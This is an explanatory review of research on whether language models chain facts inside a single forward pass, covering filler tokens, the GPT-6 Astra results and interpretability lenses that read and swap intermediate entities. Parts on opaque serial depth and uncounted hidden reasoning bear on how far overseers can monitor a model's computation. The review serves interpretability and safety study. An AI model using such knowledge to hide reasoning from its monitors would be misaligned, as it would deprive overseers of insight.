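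| | The sum of two facts | The element with that atomic number |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.0% | 36.0% |

Models can recall the periodic table well, and here they could usually work out the number too, so the drop must come mostly from having to use a number they have just computed. The ordering problem predicts this, since the network may finish the sum only after passing the layers that store the elements. The sum could also be in the wrong form for the next lookup, and these scores can't distinguish the two explanations.

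### What a right answer leaves open

When a model gets from Tesla to radon, it has very probably combined two facts: that Tesla died at 86 and that radon is element 86. It is unlikely to have memorised the pair or learned a general map from people to elements, because a network would not learn from ordinary text to treat "element numbered by age at death" as a single relation. A shortcut through frequent words would rarely lead to radon.

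But the network could still have combined the facts in more than one way. It might arrive at 86 first and then look up element 86 (sequential composition). Or it might have several plausible ages active at once, retrieve an element for each, and output the strongest candidate (parallel recall). Both methods can produce the same answer, so the answer doesn't show which one the network used. It also doesn't show whether the network represents 86 in a form that the logit lens could read, or whether the second lookup uses the same stored facts as a plain question about element 86.

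Wrong answers could be more informative than right ones. Under parallel recall, a model that fails to answer radon should often name a neighbour such as astatine, element 85, because 85 is also a plausible age. Greenblatt doesn't report which elements the models gave when they were wrong. He found that Gemini 3 Pro's sums of six facts were within 10 of the right total 75% of the time, although the typical total was nearly 300. The model can thus have an approximate number without the exact one. An approximate number would be nearly useless for the next hop, where being off by one gives a different element.

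### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Filler tokens are fixed, uninformative text that the experimenter puts between the question and the answer. *Recent LLMs Can Use Filler Tokens or Problem Repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes two versions. In one, the problem is followed by a line of numbers from 1 to, say, 300. In the other, the prompt repeats the problem several times. In both, the model must then answer immediately, and it can't record intermediate results in the extra text because it doesn't write that text.

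Filler didn't help older models. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common question-answering and maths tests with filler than without it. Claude 3 Opus was the first model for which Greenblatt could measure a benefit. On a set of 907 mostly easy competition problems, filler raised Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%, and stating the problem five times had the same effect. The content of the filler hardly mattered, since 300 words of dummy Latin worked as well as counting. Those problems involve a lot of arithmetic, so the benefit could have been limited to arithmetic. The later two-hop results make this unlikely, because looking up element 86 requires no arithmetic.

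A comment on Redwood Research's blog explains how meaningless filler text can help. Each filler position can attend to the question, so the layers there can process it, and the position that produces the answer can then use the results. Filler before the question would therefore be useless, because those positions can't attend to later text.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports direct evidence that models use filler positions. It studies two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on fact retrieval and other tasks. Attention carried information from the question through the filler to the answer. Later positions use attention to read the keys and values stored at the filler positions. When the researchers transplanted these keys and values from one example to another, the models' outputs switched accordingly. Using the filler positions doesn't guarantee a higher score, though. Greenblatt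 saw no significant gain from filler for DeepSeek V3 on arithmetic.

The extra text may instead act as a cue, for instance that the problem is hard and deserves care. Greenblatt checked this by removing the sentence that told Opus 4.5 what the filler was for. Its maths score was 50.4% without the sentence and 51.1% with it. Scores also rose gradually as he added more filler, which fits extra computation better than a simple cue. The evidence is less clear for repeated questions. When the prompt contained no solved examples, repeating the question raised Opus 4.5's score on sums of two facts from 64.7% to 84.7%. Greenblatt suggests that the repeats can replace solved examples there, but doesn't know why.

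### What "a single forward pass" still means

Filler tokens add parallel computation but no more serial steps. In a model with 80 layers, any path from the question to the answer passes through at most 80 layers, whether the prompt has 20 tokens or 320. The 300 extra positions each run through the same layers, but none can use another position's final output as input to its first layer.

Written reasoning lets a model carry out more steps in sequence, because each token it writes becomes input to the first layer. Redwood Research uses the term "opaque serial depth" for the longest path through a computation that doesn't pass through something a person could read, such as a written reasoning token. Adding filler tokens doesn't lengthen that path in an ordinary transformer.

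Greenblatt still describes an answer after filler as coming from a single forward pass. This is correct in the usual sense, but the phrase specifies only the number of layers in series. Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 60% on two-hop questions, both in a single forward pass but with very different amounts of computation.

It's puzzling that extra positions help with a task whose steps have to happen in order, since they would be no use if every position completed the first hop too late. Some positions may complete the first hop at an earlier layer than others, so that a later position can use the result in time. Or, in a form of parallel recall, different positions might look up the elements for several candidate ages, and the final position might select among them. Either explanation would fit Greenblatt's scores.

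### Ruling out hidden reasoning

Many current models can reason in text that the user doesn't see, which would invalidate a test of immediate answers. Greenblatt accepted only responses that began with the answer, and wrote the start of the model's reply where the provider allowed it.

Gemini 3 Pro was harder to control because Google provides no way to turn its reasoning off. Greenblatt accessed it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, and supplied the beginning of the reply so that the model would continue with the answer. He put 20 solved examples in each prompt, which made the model reason less often, and marked a response wrong if OpenRouter returned any reasoning with it. The model could still have done some reasoning that OpenRouter didn't return. Greenblatt thinks there is a bit less than a 10% chance that this significantly inflated Gemini's results.

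His main argument against it is that Gemini failed on four-hop questions, which would be easy with even brief reasoning. He also limited each response to 20 tokens, and removing the limit made little difference. The unusual setup could equally have lowered Gemini's scores. Even so, the 60% is less certain than the 31% for Opus 4, whose reasoning he could turn off.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

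GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, went well beyond these limits. Rohan Subramani compared it with the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 questions of his own, most of which required chaining facts. He told both models to give the answer as the first token, and ran each question at least 20 times, for 540 responses per model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

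His most useful examples are four versions of the same question. Answering the longest requires finding Albert Einstein's birth city, the longest river through that city, the national capital farthest downstream on that river, the inventor after whom that capital's international airport is named, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number. The shorter versions skip the first hops by naming Ulm, the Danube or Belgrade. The hop counts below treat counting the letters as one hop.

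| The question starts from | Hops | Astra | Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Albert Einstein | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra must have been using the start of the question, because its accuracy fell from 100% to 20% as the chain grew. All four versions have the same answer and the same ending, so a model that guessed from the ending would do about equally well on each. The difference between 70% and 62% is small enough to be chance. Astra's perfect score from Belgrade would be weak evidence on its own. Most surnames have between four and nine letters, so only a few elements are plausible and a model could guess the right one.

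Another pair of questions shows no such fall in accuracy. Subramani asked for the surname of a very famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. In a longer version, the model first had to identify a country from its flag and then that country's national drink. Astra answered both versions correctly every time, while Sol was right 0% and 5% of the time. The extra hops may have made little difference to Astra because the flag, the drink and the grain are so closely associated that a model could go straight from the flag to the grain. Subramani accepts that Astra may have skipped steps in some of his questions, but thinks this unlikely for most.

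Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one requires a fairly rare fact, and Sol's at two or three. These are impressions from a small set of hand-written questions, and he calls the study unsystematic. Running a question 50 times measures how reliably a model answers that question, but not how many similar questions it could answer. He didn't use Greenblatt's questions, so Astra's scores can't be compared directly with Gemini's 60%.

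*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a larger test, with 37 sets of tasks. In one set, called n-hop lookup, Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly, including chains of ten hops, while GPT-5.5 got 63% right. The test suite lists this task under abstract reasoning, so it probably measures how well a model follows links in the prompt, not how well it recalls facts. The two models also received different instructions, though this is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Filler still helped Astra where it had room to improve. Adding 500 filler numbers raised its score on competition maths from 77% to about 89%.

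OpenAI found the same trend in its own tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do a much wider range of tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer, where the model can't move its reasoning into the reply. The card also cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which suggest that the length of task Astra can do without written reasoning, measured by how long people need for it, may have grown about tenfold.

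OpenAI doesn't plan to let users turn off Astra's reasoning, so outside testers have to instruct the model not to reason and trust the count of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's system returns. That count was zero for all of Subramani's responses and for about 71,000 responses in the larger study's filler tests. Astra's mistakes also suggest that the count is accurate. Subramani estimates that a person who knew the facts could answer, in under two minutes, any of the factual questions that Astra sometimes missed, so a model doing uncounted reasoning should have scored above 20% on the Einstein question.

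### Whether Astra reuses its layers

In the week of Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once in a forward pass. Kahn (2026) writes in *Why Are AI Safety Experts Alarmed by Reports OpenAI's Astra Model Uses "Recurrent Depth"?* that OpenAI used the method for part of the network. OpenAI researchers objected to the alarm over the report and said that the company had limited the looping.

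OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the most specific public statement. *How Concerned Should We Be About Astra's Recurrent Architecture?* quotes him as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". From this it guesses that Astra has a somewhat shallower stack of layers than GPT-4 and runs it three or four times. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, thought that the journalist might have misunderstood the technique or meant a different one. Raschka still called the architecture a rumour on 9 September, after the release. The researchers' replies make some looping likely, but Pachocki left the architectural details for later.

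Looping would fit Astra's results well, because a network that identifies the bridge entity late could rerun the layers that store the second fact. Subramani considers this a plausible reason for the improvement. OpenAI says that Astra is simply more intelligent, which Subramani finds too vague to count as an explanation.

The comparison with Sol can't isolate the effect of looping, because the two models may also differ in size, training data and much else. As Raschka points out, reused layers add hidden computation before the next token just as ordinary layers do, so a larger model could gain in the same way without looping. A proper test would compare two models of equal depth, trained on the same text, where only one repeats its layers.

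## Looking for the intermediate entity in hidden states

If a model identifies James Joyce as an intermediate step between *Ulysses* and Dublin, his name might be readable from its hidden states. Outside researchers need the model's internal vectors to check this, so they can do it only with open models. Most of the evidence therefore comes from models much smaller and older than GPT-6 Astra.

### A first test on Llama 2

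Yang and colleagues ran the first large test in February 2024, before they built SOCRATES. They used 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types and three Llama 2 models. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The bridge entity is Stevie Wonder, and the answer is Lula.

The first-hop test applies the logit lens to the hidden state at the end of the description "the singer of 'Superstition'". The internal recall score is the logarithm of the probability that the lens gives to the first token of the bridge entity's name, here "Stevie". A single score means little, so the test compares it with the score for an altered prompt. The altered prompt either replaces the song with "Thriller", which Stevie Wonder didn't sing, or changes the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model identifies the singer, "Stevie" should score higher with the original prompt. By chance,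 this would happen half the time.

For the second hop, they ask whether the model uses the bridge entity. They compare its predictions for the two-hop prompt with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If p and q are the two probability distributions over the next token, the consistency score is

−½ [H(p, q) + H(q, p)], where H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ.

H is the cross-entropy, which is large when one distribution gives little probability to tokens that are likely under the other. A higher consistency score therefore means more similar predictions. Yang and colleagues nudge the hidden state in the direction that most increases recall of Stevie Wonder, and check whether consistency also rises. By chance, it would rise 50% of the time. The test compares predictions without checking whether they are correct, so it works even if the model is wrong about who Stevie Wonder's mother is.

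The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test, at the layer where that share was highest.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, entity replaced | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation replaced | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. Yang and colleagues suggest this could be why the compositionality gap didn't shrink in larger GPT-3 models. The gap did shrink with size in the newer models that Khandelwal and Pavlick tested, so the pattern may not extend far beyond Llama 2.

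The 71% first-hop result for the 7B model is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from the last layer, whose output is not used at any other position. A high score for "Stevie" there may only mean that the model is predicting the singer's name as the next word after the song title. The share is lower in earlier layers, whose output can still reach other positions, so the evidence there is weaker.

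In the 7B model, up to 46% of prompts passed both the entity-replacement test and the second-hop test, compared with 25% expected by chance. This adds little to the separate results, because about 45% would pass both if the two results were independent (0.71 × 0.64).

Results also varied widely between kinds of question. When the prompt asked for the president of the country with a given anthem, 92% to 100% of prompts passed the first-hop test with the anthem replaced, and 82% to 89% passed the second-hop test. The bridge entity in these prompts is a country, the type that models later handled best in SOCRATES. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 kinds had more than 64% of prompts passing both tests, the share expected if 80% passed each test. Yang and colleagues conclude that models use the two-step route, but that how often they use it depends heavily on the kind of question.

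### From "Imagine" to Yoko Ono

Biran and colleagues asked where in the network each entity appears. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and tested six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. They removed questions that failed their deletion test for shortcuts, which left about 70,000 to 74,000 for each model. They then sampled 172 to 656 of the remaining questions per model, using only those where the model answered both the two-hop question and the question about the first fact correctly.

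Their example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They apply Patchscopes at two positions, the last token of "Imagine" and the final "is". When the model processes "Imagine", it can already attend to "spouse" and "performer". Patchscopes can decode John Lennon from the early layers at that position. In the middle layers, attention carries information from "Imagine" to "is". In later layers, Patchscopes can decode Yoko Ono at "is". The feedforward layers then contribute more than attention to making her name the top prediction.

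The table shows how often each entity was readable in correctly answered questions, and the average layer at which it first became so.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, at the first entity | Average layer | Answer, at the last token | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 8.9 | 73% | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
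| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 5.4 | 80% | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 5.0 | 77% | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge entity appears at an earlier layer on average than the answer, as sequential composition predicts, but the difference is only 3.6 layers in the 80-layer model. Each average covers only the questions in which that entity was readable, so a model's two averages come from partly different questions and don't establish which entity appears first in any one question.

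The bridge entity was also readable at the last token in 34% to 75% of the correctly answered questions. In three models it appeared there later than the answer did. In Llama 3 70B, for example, the average layer was 35.2 for the bridge entity and 30.7 for the answer. Composition is still possible, since the network could use John Lennon at the position of "Imagine" and pass only the necessary information to the last token, "is". But if Lennon becomes readable at "is" only after Yoko Ono does, his appearance there can't have helped produce the answer.

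Biran and colleagues also looked for information moving from the first entity to the last token. They blocked attention between the two positions, seven layers at a time, and separately looked for the bridge entity at the last token. At least one of these checks was positive in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions. But blocking attention can't identify what information moved, because even a model that went straight from the song to Yoko Ono would need information about "Imagine" at the end of the prompt.

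Finding the bridge entity in the hidden states also does little to predict whether the model will answer correctly. It was readable at the first entity in 41% to 78% of the questions that models got wrong despite knowing both facts, and in 46% to 75% of those they got right.

### When the answer appears first

Liu and colleagues used the same Patchscopes setup on MQuAKE, a public dataset of questions with two to four hops. They tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions where the model correctly answered both the full question and a separate question about each fact involved. If the network processes the hops in order, the first bridge entity should become readable at an earlier layer than the final answer. Sometimes it didn't, which they call layer-order inversion.

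The table gives the average layer at which the bridge entity and the answer each first became readable. The bridge entity was read at the position of the first entity, and the answer at the last token. The final column counts the questions for which both were readable in Llama 3.

| Hops | GPT-J: first bridge entity | GPT-J: answer | Llama 3: first bridge entity | Llama 3: answer | Llama 3: answer strictly first |
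|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37% of 258 |
| 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46% of 185 |
| 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 70% of 116 |

On average, the order reverses only for Llama 3 on four-hop questions. Liu and colleagues report no reversal in two-hop questions, which is true of the averages, but the answer came first in more than a third of the individual two-hop questions.

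The order can be much clearer in a small model. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the logit lens to a model trained from scratch. By layer 5, the bridge entity has a high probability at the position of the first relation. The probability of the answer at the position of the second relation rises only after that layer.

### Broad recall, then selection

To explain the early answers, Liu and colleagues describe a model's prediction as a sum over different routes:

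P(answer | question) = Σ P(route | question) × P(answer | route, question).

A model can answer a two-hop question by resolving each hop in turn or by retrieving the answer directly from the wording of the question. Both routes can contribute to the same prediction, and their weights can vary from question to question.

The direct route is possible because early recall isn't limited to the first entity's position. Later positions can draw on more of the question and recall information that fits all of it before attention in the upper layers selects an answer. In the "Imagine" example, the words "spouse", "performer" and "Imagine" together might trigger recall of Yoko Ono at the last token in an early layer, while John Lennon becomes readable separately at the song's title. The sequential pattern that Biran and colleagues found would then be the most likely route but not the only one.

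Liu and colleagues tested whether early recall at the end of the prompt affects the answer. They added noise to the first entity's input vector, ran the model, and saved the damaged hidden states. They then inserted the damaged states one at a time into a normal run and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, it fell more when they inserted damaged early-layer states at the last few tokens than when they inserted damaged states at the first entity, especially with more hops. In Llama 3, the early-layer states at the last few tokens had a much smaller effect.

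In Llama 3, early states at the end of the prompt have little effect on the answer, even though the model's layer averages reverse at four hops. In GPT-J, these states have more effect, but the averages don't reverse. An answer that is readable early in Llama 3 may therefore contribute little to the model's final choice.

Some early answers may also be shortcuts. Liu and colleagues selected questions by whether the model could give the answer and the single facts, without the deletion test that Biran and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues' account allows for shortcuts, which it treats as cases where direct recall decides the answer. If many of the early answers are shortcuts, inversion would mostly show that a model can answer some MQuAKE questions without composing. It would be weaker evidence of how models combine facts when no shortcut exists.

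### Names that Patchscopes adds or misses

Patchscopes is unreliable in the early layers where inversion appears. Liu and colleagues note that hidden states from these layers can produce random text, which often mentions common entities such as countries and cities. Some of these will match the bridge entity or the answer by chance. If longer questions more often have a country or city as their answer, such matches could make the answer seem to appear early.

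Liu and colleagues filtered the generated texts by their similarity to the question. Without the filter, the answer to Llama 3's four-hop questions appeared an average of 1.4 layers before the bridge entity. This gap fell to 0.2 layers when they kept only the most similar 10% of texts across the whole dataset, and to 0.8 layers when they kept the most similar 10% for each question. The answer still came first with either filter, but the size of the gap depended heavily on how they filtered the texts.

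Coincidental matches could also affect the results of Biran and colleagues. They inserted the hidden state from each layer into every layer of the reading prompt and generated three texts each time. For a 32-layer model, this is about 3,000 texts per token position, and they counted the entity as readable if even one text named it. Since they recorded the earliest layer that succeeded, an accidental match in a low layer would make the entity seem to appear earlier than it does.

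Some matches are less likely to be random. *Bridge Routing Heads* describes a Korean question asking for the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country. When the researchers inserted a hidden state from this question into an English reading prompt, the model named Australia. The hidden state clearly contained something related to the answer, but it may have represented only Rod Laver, and the layers above the insertion point may have supplied his country.

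*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines a related problem with methods that use one language model to describe another's hidden states. The reading model may answer from its own knowledge of the world instead of from the hidden states. To separate the two sources, the researchers trained the model under study on new facts that the reading model didn't know. The reading model may fail to answer unless it could have worked out the answer from the input text alone. Biran and colleagues use the same model for both jobs, so teaching it new facts can't separate the two sources.

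Yang and colleagues' test with the altered relation gives some evidence that the bridge entity doesn't appear only because it is associated with the song. If association were the only cause, "the singer of" and "a plagiarist of" should produce about the same recall. In Llama 2 70B, recall was higher with the correct relation for 76% of prompts, so the wording of the question influences what the hidden state contains. Their method also doesn't run the model's upper layers on the hidden state, so those layers can't supply the singer.

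Patchscopes can also miss entities. Biran and colleagues could read the answer at the last token in only 71% to 86% of correctly answered questions, although the model was about to give that answer from that position, so the method must have missed it in the other 14% to 29%. If it missed bridge entities in Llama 3 8B at the same rate as it missed answers, the true share of questions with a bridge entity at the first position would be about 62%, not 46%. The true share could be even higher, because the model may represent an intermediate entity in a less readable form than an answer it is about to write. Khandelwal and Pavlick could not detect any bridge entity for some tasks.

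*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reduces such misses by inserting each hidden state several times and accepting any of an entity's known names. It also cautions that a state can produce a name that the model does not represent as the answer. The generated text might be "not Paris", or might mention Paris alongside a rival candidate. Related concepts, such as "Paris" and "cities", can also be hard to separate inside a model.

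### The reading method affects the order

A newer method, the Jacobian lens, can read intermediate entities in layers where the logit lens fails. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens multiplies a hidden state h by a matrix J before applying the vocabulary matrix W:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)).

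Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. J describes how a small change to a hidden state in that layer affects the model's final layer, averaged over 1,000 texts and over the current and later token positions. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the hidden state unchanged. It assumes all layers represent information in the same way, which is a reasonable approximation only near the end of the network.

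Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses on a question that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers using Mars as the intermediate entity. The Jacobian lens produced "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red". The logit lens produced "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but meaningless fragments in the lower ones. The tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, gave "red" from 38% of the way up the network onwards, with "Mars" appearing only at lower ranks.

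Someone who used only the tuned lens would therefore conclude that the answer came before the intermediate entity. The lens makes the answer appear early because it is trained to predict the model's output from earlier layers. Patchscopes has no such training, but it runs further layers on the inserted state, which could turn a partial result into an answer. Layer-order inversion would be more convincing if the Jacobian lens also showed it in the same questions.

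*MicroLens* (2026) finds a similar difference between lenses in Google's small Gemma 3 4B model, for prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the city's name, the Jacobian lens ranks the state among its top five words from about layer 7, while the logit lens does so only from layer 22. At the last token, the state appears at an earlier layer than its capital with both lenses, so the order of the hops is the same in each.

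Researchers can also read intermediate results in much larger open models. *Reading Between the Dots* tests DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which have 671 billion and about a trillion parameters, on questions such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. It applies the logit lens to filler tokens in the prompts. When the models answered correctly, the name of the intermediate city or chemical element was among the top two words 67% of the time for DeepSeek and 62% for Kimi. A language model given the top 50 words identified the name more than 90% of the time. The second step is spelling rather than recalling another fact, so these results are evidence only for the first hop of a factual question.

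The same study looked at sums of two remembered facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. When DeepSeek answered correctly, both numbers were readable in the filler positions, and their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, the two numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled both facts but failed to combine them.

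### Present without being used, and used without being readable

A model may not use an entity that is present in its hidden state. *MicroLens* can find "Texas" in the hidden state at one token of the Dallas prompt, but replacing it there with "California" leaves the answer as Austin. The same replacement at the word "Dallas" changes the answer to Sacramento.

Gurnee and colleagues show that whether a model uses a concept that is readable in its hidden states also depends on the task. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and asked it to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or notice a switch to another language. The name of the language was readable about equally often across these tasks. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as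 the author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed the switch.

They also found that the lens can miss information the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of equal length, it broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have tracked their length. Yet the lens showed no numbers in the hidden states. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked the model for the length directly. The lens can detect only concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses as a single token, and it misses most of the information in the hidden states.

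*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) uses a stricter test, which inserts a hidden state that supposedly represents r1(e1) into a question with a different second relation, such as r7. If the model then answers r7(r1(e1)), the state must represent an entity that other relations can use. For *Ulysses*, one could take the state from the question about the author's birthplace and insert it into a question about the spouse of another novel's author. The model should name Joyce's wife, Nora Barnacle, if the state represents Joyce in a usable form, but not if it represents only Dublin.

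## Whether changing the intermediate entity changes the answer

If a model uses the bridge entity, replacing Joyce with Kafka inside the network should change its answer from Dublin to Prague. This is a stronger test than removing Joyce, because almost any damage to a hidden state can make the right answer less likely, but random damage is very unlikely to produce Prague.

### From Dallas to Austin

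Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) provides the clearest case. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model, correctly completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's feedforward layers using 30 million "features", which are artificial neurons that are mostly inactive at any one time. Many features respond to a single recognisable concept. For example, four features active on the Dallas prompt respond most strongly to the exact word "capital", and another responds to words for "capital" in several languages.

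They then drew an attribution graph for one prompt, in which each node is an active feature and each connection measures how much one feature contributes to another or to the answer. They kept the original model's attention patterns fixed and added correction terms wherever the second network failed to match the original. They then dropped the nodes and connections that contributed little, and manually grouped features with related meanings.

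In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate a group of features that promotes the names of capitals in general. Together with the Texas features, this group promotes Austin. But the Dallas features also connect directly to the features that promote Austin, so the graph contains a shortcut as well as the two-step route. The shortcut isn't surprising, since plenty of text mentions both cities. The filter that Yang and colleagues used for SOCRATES would almost certainly have removed this question.

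The graph describes the imitation network, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing features in Claude itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the general capitals group, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the general capitals group but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Claude therefore represents the state and the relation separately enough for researchers to disturb one without much affecting the other.

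The researchers ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to identify the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered Sacramento. In the graph for the Oakland prompt, a different group of features promotes Sacramento, so the researchers had inserted only the state, and the model still had to produce the capital.

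They also replaced Texas with other places. When the new place wasn't a US state, they sometimes had to activate its features more strongly to change the answer. They suggest this is because those features fit less naturally into the circuit the model was using.

The swap doesn't show how much the original answer depended on the Texas features and how much on the direct connection from Dallas. If the California features are strong enough, they can override the direct connection however important it normally is. Suppressing the Texas features doesn't show this either, because setting them to a negative value pushes the model away from Texas instead of just removing their effect.

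### Exchanging one concept for another

Anthropic's later method takes the strength of the swap from the model itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the Jacobian lens, which assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction in the space of hidden states. Let v₁ be the direction for Texas and v₂ the direction for California. The method finds the amounts c₁ and c₂ of each in the hidden state h and exchanges them:

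h′ = h + (c₂ − c₁)v₁ + (c₁ − c₂)v₂.

The swap gives the California direction the strength that the Texas direction had and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. Researchers can scale the swap up if they want a larger effect.

Such a swap leaves most of the original concept's vector unchanged. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the lens directions capture only 6% to 7% of the variance of a concept's vector. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping only the captured part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. This task has no second hop, but the result suggests that a small part of the vector can have the most effect on what the model does next.

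The Dallas result doesn't depend on one model or method, since the same swap worked on Gemma 3 4B in *MicroLens*. But similar swaps don't always work. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) tested models that take pictures as well as text. Replacing the country inside the model changed an answer from Ottawa to Athens, but replacing Denmark with Jamaica didn't produce the right airport code.

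A swap can fail even if the model uses the country to find the answer. The airport swap may have changed too little of the country's representation, or the model may retrieve airport codes less reliably than capitals. Huang and Wang found that swaps generally had stronger effects when they represented each concept by a larger set of related words, not just by its name.

### Early attempts to repair wrong answers

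Before these swaps, researchers tried to correct two-hop answers by inserting missing information. In *Memory Injections* (2023), Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues proposed that models often fail because they don't recall the bridge entity. They converted the entity's name into a vector using the model's vocabulary matrix, multiplied the vector by a chosen strength, and added it to the attention output of one layer. They tested this on GPT-2 Small (12 layers) and GPT-2 Large (36 layers), using 106 handwritten prompts and 1,000 generated from templates.

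The table shows the average relative change in the probability of the correct answer, at the layer and strength that worked best.

| Model and prompts | Layer | Bridge entity added | Common words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, handwritten | 7 | +45% | −8% to −6% |
| GPT-2 Small, generated | 6 | +424% | −17% to +2% |
| GPT-2 Large, handwritten | 14 | +68% | −10% to −4% |
| GPT-2 Large, generated | 8 | +204% | +4% to +18% |

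The largest gain is small in absolute terms. The average probability GPT-2 Small initially gave the correct answer on the generated prompts was 0.09%, and five times that is still under half a percent. These are changes in probability, not in the share of questions answered correctly.

Comparing the bridge entity with common words is a weak test, because the entity's name may promote the answer by association. For the prompt "The highest peak in the world is located in the", adding "Mount Everest" raised the probability of "Himalayan" from 3% to 23%, but the two names often appear together. A better test would add "Mont Blanc" and check whether the model's answer shifted towards the Alps.

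Patchscopes tried moving the model's own result instead of adding a name. One of its prompts is "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". The experiment took the hidden state at the end of the company's description, where the model may already have identified Microsoft, and inserted it at the end of "The current CEO of". It also blocked attention between the two parts of the prompt, so the CEO part could use the company only through the inserted state.

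Vicuna 13B, a model based on Llama, could recall both facts for only 46 of the 1,104 two-hop questions generated. It answered 20% of those 46 correctly without help and 50% with the repair. With a prompt to think step by step instead, it answered 36% correctly, though its output was limited to 20 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

The 50% is an upper estimate of how well the repair works, because the researchers counted a question as repaired if any combination of source and target layers gave the right answer. Vicuna 13B has 40 layers, so there are 1,600 combinations. Even so, the result suggests that the first hop had often produced something the second hop could use if it was in the right place. Biran and colleagues later repaired some answers by back-patching, which copies a hidden state into an earlier layer.

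### Erasing the bridge and editing the model

*Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of removing and supplying the bridge entity in Llama 2 7B and OpenAlpaca 3B. To remove it, they edited the hidden state at the last token in layers 15 to 20 so that the logit lens gave the entity's tokens the lowest score in the vocabulary, while changing the other scores as little as possible. This made the correct answer less likely, whereas removing randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect.

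This supports a causal role for the bridge entity, but the removal couldn't change one token's score without affecting others, because a hidden state has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. Erasing "United States" might also weaken "Washington" directly, for example, and erasing random tokens doesn't control for that.

Next, they looked for a way to correct wrong answers. Llama 2 said that the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective, came from France, but Dupin's creator was the American writer Edgar Allan Poe. For questions like this, they ran the model on the two-hop question and then on the question that names the bridge entity, here Poe. They copied the output of one attention or feedforward part at a time from the second run into the first. Copying attention output at the last token in layer 18 or 19 helped most.

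They then made the correction permanent by editing the weights that produce this attention output, so that the two-hop question would produce the same output as the question about Poe. The next table gives the share of questions for which the correct answer became more likely than the model's original wrong answer.

| | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, edited question | 59.5% | 87.5% |
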